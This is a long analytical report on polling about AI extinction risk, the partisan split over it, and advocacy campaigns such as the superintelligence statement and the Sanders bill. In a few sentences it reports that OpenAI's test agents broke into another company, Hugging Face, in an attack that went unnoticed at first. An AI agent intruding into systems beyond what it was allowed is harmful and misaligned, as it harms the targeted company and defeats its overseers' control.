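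Pew's question covers every kind of worry about AI, from cheating at school to extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives figures for worry about extinction. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 per cent. A three-point conservative lead had become a 17-point liberal lead, again a shift of 20 points, but this time liberals accounted for 19 of them. Conservatives had become less worried about AI in daily life, but their concern about extinction had barely changed.

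Trump's "hoax" remark cannot have caused the split, because it came after Pew's June 2026 survey. In a YouGov poll of 2,177 adults that February and March, 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans worried that some technology would end the human race, though YouGov did not specify AI. But in data that Clearer Thinking collected in October 2025, political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI, which fits Pew's near-tie that year. The Democratic lead seems to have opened mostly between then and the following summer.

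Who was in power may explain part of the change. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office in 2025, and technology executives competed for his attention. Basu describes the data centres and chip factories as monuments to a boom that Trump sees as his own. A liberal with no opinion of AI in 2023 could have come to dislike it by 2026 because of its association with Trump and those executives. Consistent with this, Democratic concern stayed at 46 per cent through 2024 and rose only after Trump took office. But Republican concern had begun falling under Biden, so Trump's return can't account for all of the change.

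Liberals may also fear extinction from AI because they had come to dislike it for other reasons. The share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58 to 75 per cent between 2024 and 2026, while the Republican share barely changed. In YouGov's February and March poll, 75 per cent of Democrats worried about technology's effect on the environment, compared with 39 per cent of Republicans. People who already think AI will take their jobs and deplete local water supplies may readily tell a pollster that they also worry about human extinction.

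Another possible explanation is experience with the technology. YouGov (2026) found in March that 28 per cent of very conservative Americans used AI regularly, compared with 18 per cent of the very liberal, even though more of the very liberal had tried it. Regular use might make AI seem less frightening, or frightened people might avoid it. Gallup (2026) found that Republicans were still the most trusting political group on AI, but their trust had fallen the most in a year, from 41 to 35 per cent.

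Cohen's experiments suggest that Trump's posts could have widened the gap after 14 September. A liberal who distrusts Trump might worry more because he told her not to. A Politico poll ran from 13 to 15 September, so some of its 2,064 respondents answered before the posts. Public First, a London research company (not the American super PAC network of the same name), did the fieldwork. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the results by 2024 vote.

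| Answer | Voted on the right | Voted on the left |
|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate risk | 27% | 29% |
| Pause AI development | 44% | 58% |
| Continue AI development | 40% | 28% |

The first three rows add up to 61 per cent of voters on the right and 72 per cent on the left who saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The right's share was 11 points lower, but most voters on the right were still worried about something the president was calling a hoax. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, stressed how closely the two sides agreed.

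YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll taken a few days later, between 18 and 21 September, found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. This 24-point gap is the largest of the four, but it covers AI risks of every kind and counts only people who chose "very serious". To measure the effect of the posts, a pollster would have to ask the same question shortly before and after them.

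The polls therefore don't show that association with the left has driven conservatives away from the subject, but it may have kept more of them from becoming concerned. Conservative concern about extinction did not change between 2023 and 2026, even though AI became far more capable and OpenAI's test agents broke into another company. If conservatives would otherwise have reacted as liberals did, the association may have kept their concern as many as 20 points lower. But it may have had no effect if conservatives simply use AI more and fear it less.

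### What happened when the billionaires left the script?

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same warning and varying only its apparent author. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a less controlled but still informative test. In late July and in August, groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened to messages about AI.

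The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who build the technology, were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The split is a little surprising, because Musk was one of Trump's best-known supporters and the left is usually more hostile to technology billionaires. Liberals may have believed the warnings because they seemed to go against the speakers' own interests, while conservatives may have heard rich men asking the government to regulate an industry they already led.

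In August Engagious replaced the three executives in its script with a simple account of the July attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Talk of future catastrophe now seemed plausible to people who might earlier have called it scaremongering. Engagious also admitted in the new script that the danger sounded like a Hollywood film, and participants responded by bringing up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

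Engagious changed too much at once to show that the messengers were the problem. Besides removing the executives, it added a real event, acknowledged the science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more successful claim that it is dehumanising. Adding an event might have made the first script more convincing even with the executives in it. Dial groups are also too small to represent the country.

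In the first round, participants supported all six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch". Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but were more receptive to specific measures. A distrusted messenger may therefore make people doubt the danger without turning them against modest safeguards. A pause requires a much larger sacrifice, and in Politico's poll, left and right disagreed more about a pause than about the danger.

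## How have advocates tried to widen the range of speakers?

Where people distrust effective altruists, technology executives or the left, campaigners can recruit speakers from other groups. The Future of Life Institute made its most prominent attempt to do this on 22 October 2025, when it published a short statement against superintelligence. The signatories included Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

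The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute's preamble mentions worries ranging from the loss of jobs and civil liberties to national security risks and extinction, so people could sign for very different reasons, as they could with the 2023 pause letter.

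Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In practice it could work much like a ban, because AI scientists disagree so widely about the danger that a consensus might take decades, and the public could still refuse even then. The statement also leaves open who would judge whether either condition had been met. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the loose wording by comparing it to laws against child pornography, where legislators first agreed that they wanted a ban and then worked out who counted as a child. But those legislators could already see what they were banning, whereas a law against superintelligence has to stop companies before they build it, and people who agree on the goal may disagree about how early to stop them.

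AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories at the statement's launch. The Future of Life Institute claimed over 15,000 signatures by that evening. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, reported 29,000 within days, and a Center for AI Safety newsletter later reported more than 50,000. Counts after that are unreliable. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters showed 134,015 signatures for the statement, but in July the statement's own website showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Even the lower figure is more than twice the total for the pause letter.

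The institute cared more about who signed. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, an Associated Press report, it included Bannon and Beck to appeal to Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement. For religious listeners, the signatories included the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Moore calling the creation of such machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Churchgoers can agree that creating them is immoral without following any argument about a machine's goals.

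### The missing executives

Tegmark wrote to the heads of all the major American AI developers, though he told the Associated Press he hadn't expected them to sign. He later said none had. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023, which didn't require them to do anything.

Without the executives, the new statement lost its best signal of credibility. Even a reader who knows nothing about AI can see that it is odd for the makers of a product to warn that it might kill everyone. Campaigners also had no promise to hold the executives to, although the executives had made none in 2023 either. But the call for prohibition was hard to dismiss as marketing, because the companies it would restrain had refused to support it. Conservatives who distrust technology billionaires also had one less reason to ignore it.

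Part of Tegmark's purpose was to separate the executives from the other signatories. He divides people who worry about AI into those who want their own company or country to build superintelligence first, as safely as possible, and those who don't want anyone to race towards it. Both groups had signed in 2023, and he thought most politicians were unaware of the difference. He told the Associated Press that he sympathised with executives caught in a race, and that campaigners should "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the American government stepped in.

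Tegmark also warned against assuming that everyone at an AI company belonged to the first camp. An employee at one of the leading companies had told him he would sign if he did not fear for his career. Tegmark invited people in that position to send him a promise to sign if, say, five or ten colleagues did the same, so that nobody would have to go first.

### From a list to a coalition

In March 2026 the institute published a longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies, as well as ControlAI and PauseAI. Tegmark involved some allies earlier in the process than the institute had with the pause letter. Randi Weingarten, who leads the teachers' union, told The Verge that she and Tegmark had talked over several months and that she had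 helped draft the declaration. Tegmark also invited Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme *War Room*, to meetings in Manhattan and New Orleans.

Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* counts 34 principles in the declaration, including a ban on legal personhood for AI, labels on AI-generated content, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. A list that long gives both a teachers' union and a church something to support, but it makes each signature less informative, because a union that signs to get AI-generated content labeled has not necessarily endorsed the argument about extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

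Humans First tried to build a similar alliance among ordinary voters. According to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, one of its organisers, Jeremy Ornstein, had spent four years at the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump. Alex McCoy handled alliances with the left, and Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump, handled those with the right. Allen was a senior fellow. In March 2026, several dozen people with little else in common politically came to its meeting in a New York church hall.

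Kremer became chair in April. In May the group led an open letter in which more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, asked the president to have the government test and approve the most powerful models before release (first reported in Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). The letter put part of Trump's base at odds with a White House that wanted light regulation. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists a Future of Life Institute employee among the signatories, so the letter was not entirely a spontaneous protest from the right. The signatories also asked for much less than a ban, and conservatives in Engagious's groups had supported government testing even when they doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe.

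A speaker whom one audience trusts may repel another. Kremer helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. She also denied the 2020 election result and was prominent in conspiracy theory movements about COVID and Obama's citizenship. Liberals who hear about AI risk from her have good reason to question how she judges evidence.

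Kremer did not fully protect Humans First from attacks by the right either. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether she was the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement that effective altruists had launched. Berrien's *Fake MAGA?* accused the group of posing as conservative while using a left-wing network to organise protests against data centres. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* claimed that effective altruists had founded the group and that its website did not mention them. These accounts are hostile, and Kremer could sincerely oppose the AI companies whoever recruited her. But critics can expose an undisclosed founder, and conservatives who find out may trust the next messenger less.

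### Can campaigners drop the label?

Advocates have an obvious reason to avoid the name "effective altruism". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, attacked the movement by name during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Many people who warn about AI never belonged to the movement and can honestly say so. Others left and dropped the label out of real disagreement, because they think the movement's money and influence support the companies racing to build superintelligence.

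An organisation does not widen the range of speakers by changing its name or description while keeping the same people and donors. When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, for instance, the groups it funds did not become any more independent of each other. Humans First might have given its opponents less to write about if it had named its founders on its website and explained why conservatives had joined them.

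### Sanders, Bannon and the next sentence

In December 2025 Bernie Sanders described AI mainly as a threat to jobs. Bowden, in *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*, quotes him asking whether the billionaires behind the technology stayed up at night worrying about working people. By September 2026 he was calling AI an existential threat to humanity. It is hard to say who persuaded him. He has met Yudkowsky and Soares, but he has also spoken with Hinton, and by that September the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

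On 23 September, Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in Congress, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to their summary, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet department had rules and a system for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

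Someone could consistently sign the 2025 statement and reject this bill, because the bill goes further. Its prohibition would be permanent, while the statement's could end. The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as a system that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The bill would cover a system that exceeds human performance "across most domains", a threshold developers might reach much sooner, or one capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. It would also pause work on less powerful systems, which the statement does not mention.

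This time, some AI company employees came forward even though no executive had signed first. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind among the bill's supporters. The engineer, who stressed that he was not speaking for his employer, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

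Sanders and Casar's bill to ban AI superintelligence had little chance in a Republican Congress, and they did not present it as cross-party. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that they call it a top priority for Democrats if the party wins both chambers. That may be the quickest way to get a bill onto one party's agenda, but it also marks the bill as a Democratic proposal in the eyes of Republicans. In Britain, Alex Sobel had introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence two weeks earlier with support from several parties, according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*.

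Sanders and Bannon had appeared one after the other the week before, at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), an NPR report, describes a packed ballroom of nearly 300 people, including clergy, actors and parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Sanders hoped that Trump and President Xi would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon, who said "We're not doomers," wanted to stop exchanging chips and knowledge with China and to expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories.

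Their positions overlap a little, because Sanders's bill lists export controls among the ways to stop other countries from building superintelligence. But Sanders would combine them with an agreement with China, whereas Bannon's proposals would treat China as an enemy to shut out. A treaty would need inspectors and some trust between the two countries' scientists, and a mass expulsion would make both harder to achieve. The two men can appear together because they agree that the companies are dangerous and that the public should have a say, but they don't agree on enough to write a law together.

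The word "superintelligence" has become another problem. The day before Sanders introduced the bill, Trump told the United Nations that the American government would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its documents, because "artificial" made it sound fake. If the new usage spreads, a call to prohibit superintelligence will sound to many people like a call to prohibit AI altogether, which most of the signatories say they don't want.

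### Should advocates keep quiet about everything else?

What advocates say about other subjects matters more as their coalition widens. The essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* compares them to an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She warns Congress and raises money to deflect it, but between television appearances she posts constantly about zoning reform. Even if she is right about zoning, her audience will wonder how real the asteroid can be if she has attention to spare, and people who dislike her views on housing will start to treat the asteroid as one more political cause.

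The essayist accepts that the cause needs political measures such as treaties, licences and limits on computing power, but calls opinions on immigration or the Middle East "hobby politics" that use up credibility the whole movement shares. The essayist wants safety organisations to take no position on anything except AI, and wants the movement's most public figures to keep other causes to themselves. The essayist also argues that the movement must cultivate champions on both left and right, because opponents will try to make the issue partisan anyway.

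One reader replied that the left was the natural ally, since it already wanted to restrain AI, while the right mostly wanted to beat China. The reader thought that an aversion to the left had made safety-minded people too trusting of commercial motives, and that many had gone to work for the companies now racing each other. The essayist answered that much of the left thinks AI is a scam that doesn't work, which is nearly the opposite of thinking it could end the world, and named worried Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis. Sanders's bill weakens the claim about the left. The point about Republicans still matters, because they held the White House and Congress, and a law that depends on one party may not survive the next election.

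The same reader's more fundamental objection was that AI would most likely kill everyone by first giving a few people extreme power over the rest, and that this dictatorship would then turn into something worse. Laws that reserved advanced AI for a few approved companies or governments could make such a dictatorship more likely. If he is right, opposing concentrated power is part of AI safety rather than a separate cause. The Pro-Human Declaration already includes it among its five themes. But almost any political dispute involves power, so an advocate who accepts his argument still needs some way to decide which disputes to stay out of.

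A former physicist who does outreach for ControlAI gives similar advice about individual conduct. He argues that audiences follow influencers because they like them, but listen to professionals for their knowledge. A professional can say that an unrelated question is outside her expertise, and most people will respect that. He cites a public conversation in which Hinton told Sanders that a persuasive AI could get people to invade the Capitol without being there itself. Sanders paused for a long time and changed the subject. The example makes sense as an explanation of persuasion, but Kremer could hardly repeat it to a conservative audience, given her connection with the January 6 rally.

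Several readers doubted that professional reserve still works. One pointed out that people are good at guessing an expert's politics, and thought that an expert who openly admitted an unpopular view might seem more honest than one who appeared to hide it. Nobody seems to have tested either approach with AI researchers. The advice to be reserved also can't apply to the allies whom the Future of Life Institute recruited. Bannon and Sanders are useful because their followers trust them on other subjects, and neither will stop talking about immigration or health care, so the institute can only balance one ally's politics with another's.

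### Does a cross-party list change anyone's mind?

The institute has published polls alongside both texts, but neither measures the effect of the names. The survey released with the 2025 statement found that 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which overstates the result, since someone can want more regulation and still want America to develop superintelligence first.

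For the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), pollsters asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between opposing statements about AI. More than eight in ten wanted human oversight and wanted companies held accountable for harm. The poll took place on 19 and 20 February, about two weeks before the declaration appeared, so it can't show that seeing Bannon's name next to a trade union's changed anyone's mind. The results do suggest that the declaration's principles were already popular, which may be why such different groups could sign it.

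Cohen's experiments give some reason to expect an effect, because his students followed their own party's position almost regardless of the policy. But he named only one party at a time. A conservative who sees both Bannon and Rice on a list might conclude that the issue isn't partisan, or might think less of Bannon for joining her. Researchers could test this by showing randomly chosen voters the same statement with Bannon and Beck's names, with Rice and Prince Harry's, with all four, or with none, but no such experiment on the 2025 statement seems to exist. In the months after the list appeared, Democrats became clearly more worried about AI than Republicans, though the gap might have been wider without the list.

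The list has been more visibly useful for persuading politicians that they would not be alone. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, cited Bannon, Mullen and Rice almost a year later as evidence of "growing political momentum" for an international ban. The name of Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under presidents of both parties, might reassure a nervous legislator, just as British MPs found it easier to sign ControlAI's statement once their colleagues had. The list did not persuade Trump, who called the danger a hoax four months after his own allies had asked him for mandatory tests.

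Repeated contact may persuade people more than the names on an open letter. One reader of the ControlAI employee's advice cited the sociologist Damon Centola, who argues that people tend to adopt a new position after hearing it from several people they know. Humans First's town halls come closer to providing that kind of contact. Allen promoted them on *War Room*, and the group held nine in less than a month, four of them in Florida in the first week, according to Spitfire News. Surveying attendees briefly at the door and again by phone a few weeks later would show whether they had changed their minds or had already agreed with Allen.

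## Did the campaigns move public opinion, or did events?

Most Americans told pollsters in the autumn of 2026 that AI worried them, and about a third gave answers that amounted to real fear for humanity's survival. Campaigners had been trying to raise such concern since 2023. But in 2026 AI agents also broke into a real company, the country fought over data centres, and people who build AI issued a series of warnings, so widespread worry doesn't by itself show that the campaigns worked.

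### How the question changes the answer

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll two weeks earlier, 63 per cent rated the risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity as at least moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

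ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked a stricter question in October, and only 33 per cent of respondents saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June, in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

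| Poll, 2026 | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Very concerned about that threat to survival | 38% |
| Politico, September | A significant risk, or almost certain | 37% |
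| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos, October | A high risk of extinction | 33% |
| Jain, May and June | Extinction is likely | 27% |
| Politico, September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

The 73 per cent includes people who worry about extinction only as a possibility. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred may still be concerned because so much would be lost, so "concern" combines how likely people think extinction is with how bad they think it would be. The stricter questions produced fairly similar results, with between a quarter and two fifths of Americans giving a strong answer under each wording and roughly another third expressing some worry.

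A figure above 70 per cent is also not new. In a YouGov poll of registered voters in August 2023, 75 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Most Americans Concerned About Rapid Artificial Intelligence Growth* (2023). The two polls aren't directly comparable, because YouGov asked about belief and Quinnipiac asked about concern. But a similar question produced similar figures three years earlier, so 73 per cent alone doesn't prove a surge in 2026.

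The answers a poll offers matter just as much when it asks what to do about AI. When Politico offered a choice between pausing and continuing development, 48 per cent chose to pause and 31 per cent to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. PauseAI can truthfully say that nearly half the country favours a pause, but many of those people would probably accept a slowdown instead.

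These worried people do not all have the same danger in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. In the CBS poll, most people worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, but a larger share worried about misuse. The 73 per cent includes both people who fear a terrorist using a chatbot and people who fear a machine takeover, though the first group may be satisfied once companies stop giving the public access to their models.

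### Worried, but not voting on it

Jain's poll also asked voters for their two most important issues, and 6 per cent named AI. Among the 27 per cent who thought AI was likely to end humanity, only about one in 13 did.

Some of them may have thought politicians couldn't do anything about it. Others may not have meant their answer literally, since telling a pollster that AI will destroy us is an easy and vivid way to express dislike. The second explanation seems likely for at least some of the 17 per cent who told Politico that destruction was almost certain, because people who firmly believed that would surely put it near the top of any list.

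The same person can worry about AI taking jobs and about AI escaping human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose main concern was self-driving trucks taking his job. He also brought up *The Terminator*, and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." The article reports an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which about eight in ten people thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers.

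Advocates know about this gap. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already want AI developed more carefully, but that "it isn't yet extremely important to them". The organisation expects future incidents to change that suddenly. The November exit polls can't be compared with Jain's 6 per cent because they asked about AI and data centres together.

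### The same question, asked again

Our World in Data warns that few polls on AI give comparable figures over many years. The best American series on extinction comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI could end the human race. It first asked 20,810 adults in April 2023, just after the pause letter. YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November, MarketingProfs reports the result from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two more results.

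| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern fell by ten points in the 20 months after the pause letter, then regained most of that by the summer of 2025. In September 2026 YouGov found 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives concerned. If moderates were in between, the national figure was probably around 50 per cent, slightly above its level at the time of the letter. Concern had therefore risen since 2024, but only modestly given how much more capable AI had become over three years.

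Most of the latest rise in fear of AI appears to have come after March 2026. In February and March of that year, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41 per cent were concerned. Since AI is a technology, this figure should have been higher if fear of AI had already climbed well above the 43 per cent of June 2025, though people don't always answer so logically.

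Broader unease about AI followed a different course. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life went from 37 per cent in 2021 to 38 in 2022, jumped to 52 in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 since. The latest survey ended on 28 June 2026, before the summer's incidents.

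Other measures were still worsening after Pew's had levelled off. In YouGov's surveys, the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 per cent in April 2025. Six months after the March release, following the summer's events, the figure was 53 per cent.

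### Five events in 2026

Public opinion changed first on a local issue, the building of data centres. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that polls by Gallup, Heatmap and Echelon Insights show opinion moving from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March. By September at least 71 per cent of Americans opposed having a data centre built in their own area, a higher share than opposed a nuclear power plant there. Electricity prices were a large part of the reason, with 77 per cent worried about higher rates.

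The attack on Hugging Face followed in July, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face noticed it at first. The same month, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. Their request was milder than that of the 2023 pause letter, but this one came from people who would themselves have to slow down.

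Then, in the second week of September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which made a similar complaint, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", and his post drew about one million views in 48 hours. A view is one appearance of a post on a screen, so 100 million views came from fewer than 100 million people, although Lichtenberg at one point treats the two as the same.

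Some of Coxon's former colleagues supported his case. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling a superintelligence. Another safety researcher there called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Days later Dario Amodei published his call for slower development, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) credits the warnings from current and former staff with prompting him to write it.

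All the September polls described above came after Coxon's post, and only Jain's and YouGov's earlier surveys included a comparable question about extinction in the weeks before it. The attack, the letter, the resignation and the essay also happened within about two months. No poll can separate their effects cleanly, though the longer series make some explanations less likely than others.

### Did the campaigns prepare the ground?

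Polling since 2023 mostly suggests that the campaigns did not build up public concern. If they had, concern should have risen during their largest efforts and stayed up afterwards. YouGov's figure drifted down through 2024, when PauseAI was protesting and ControlAI was starting its briefings. It recovered between March and June 2025, before Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the statement against superintelligence and the $8 million advertising campaign. Responses to the question about "a technology" showed no sign of a jump in the months after the book and the statement appeared.

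The best evidence that the campaigns moved public opinion comes from Britain in 2023. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) describes a poll question that asks Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. In 2016 only 5 per cent chose robots or AI. After six years of tracking, the share suddenly rose by ten points, around the time the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement was in the headlines. YouGov mentions both the statement and ChatGPT, which had appeared only months earlier. But a clever chatbot does not in itself suggest extinction. Somebody had to make that connection, and the campaigners' letters probably helped.

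In late 2024, 49 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were worried about it, compared with 36 per cent of others. We would expect this if the argument persuades those who hear it. But Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, on a survey by Chapman University, reports that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. Reading about AI may make people more worried, and using it may make them less so.

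The campaigns' influence is easier to see among politicians. Within about two days of Coxon's post, a former British Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. ControlAI had been briefing parliamentarians on such ideas for two years, and the House of Lords had debated a moratorium in January. When Hinton resigned in May 2023, hardly any politician had such a proposal ready.

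### Did events do the work?

If events moved public opinion, fear of AI should have jumped after July and been strongest about the kind of thing that had just happened. The second prediction fits the October ABC poll, where 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than for any other danger listed, including job losses at 65 per cent. But no earlier version of that question exists, and people have worried about hackers for decades.

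General attitudes to AI changed little. Answers to Quinnipiac's question on AI's harm and good hardly changed between March and September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 per cent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll ending on 20 September thought AI was having a negative impact on society, the most since Reuters began asking in March. That was only three points higher than in August, and with 1,277 respondents, a change that small could be chance. Most people in Engagious's August groups had never heard of the Hugging Face attack, which would explain why an event that alarmed specialists made so little difference at first.

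Attitudes to AI began to sour before the backlash against data centres, though data centres otherwise look like a better explanation. Expectations of AI's effect on society had worsened by 13 points by June 2025, at least eight months before polls turned against data centres. Dislike of AI may have fed the backlash as much as the backlash fed it. Gallup's survey showed attitudes cooling in 2026 after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults, who are worried about work. The AI fears that entered the Chapman survey's top ten for the first time that spring were about harm to politics and the economy.

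Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that opposition to data centres and fear of extinction are "two distinct channels of opposition", and polling by party supports this. About 60 per cent of Americans favoured limits on new data centres, regardless of party, in an AP poll reported by Common Dreams. In the ABC poll, 40 per cent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24 per cent of Republicans. If the same feeling lay behind both answers, the gap between the parties should have been similar on each.

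Politico also surveyed people outside the United States. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report, gives results for Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France, with over 2,000 people in each country. Between 55 and 65 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 45 to 51 per cent preferred a pause. Electricity bills in Virginia or the president's posts can't explain those answers. Americans were more likely to think destruction almost certain, at 17 per cent compared with an average of about 11 per cent elsewhere.

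### Were the insiders believed?

Insiders had one clear advantage over activists in September, because the public tended to think they were sincere. In Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying, while 26 per cent thought they were marketing their products. Yet in the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The two findings are compatible, because people can distrust these leaders in general and still listen when they say their own products are dangerous.

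But insiders had issued warnings before without much effect. YouGov asked its question in April 2023, before Hinton left Google and the heads of three leading companies signed the extinction statement. By November, after both events, concern had fallen three points. Leike and Sharma were also insiders. If a warning from inside the industry were enough to move opinion, it should have done so in 2023 or 2024.

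Unlike them, Coxon had open support from colleagues who still worked there, and it came two months after a letter with over a thousand names. A single resignation can look like a grudge. The polling also fits this explanation. Fear of extinction has grown since 2023 almost entirely among liberals, the group that found the executives' warnings convincing when Engagious played them in July. This evidence is suggestive at most, because liberals also had political reasons to turn against AI.

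### Did one post start a cascade?

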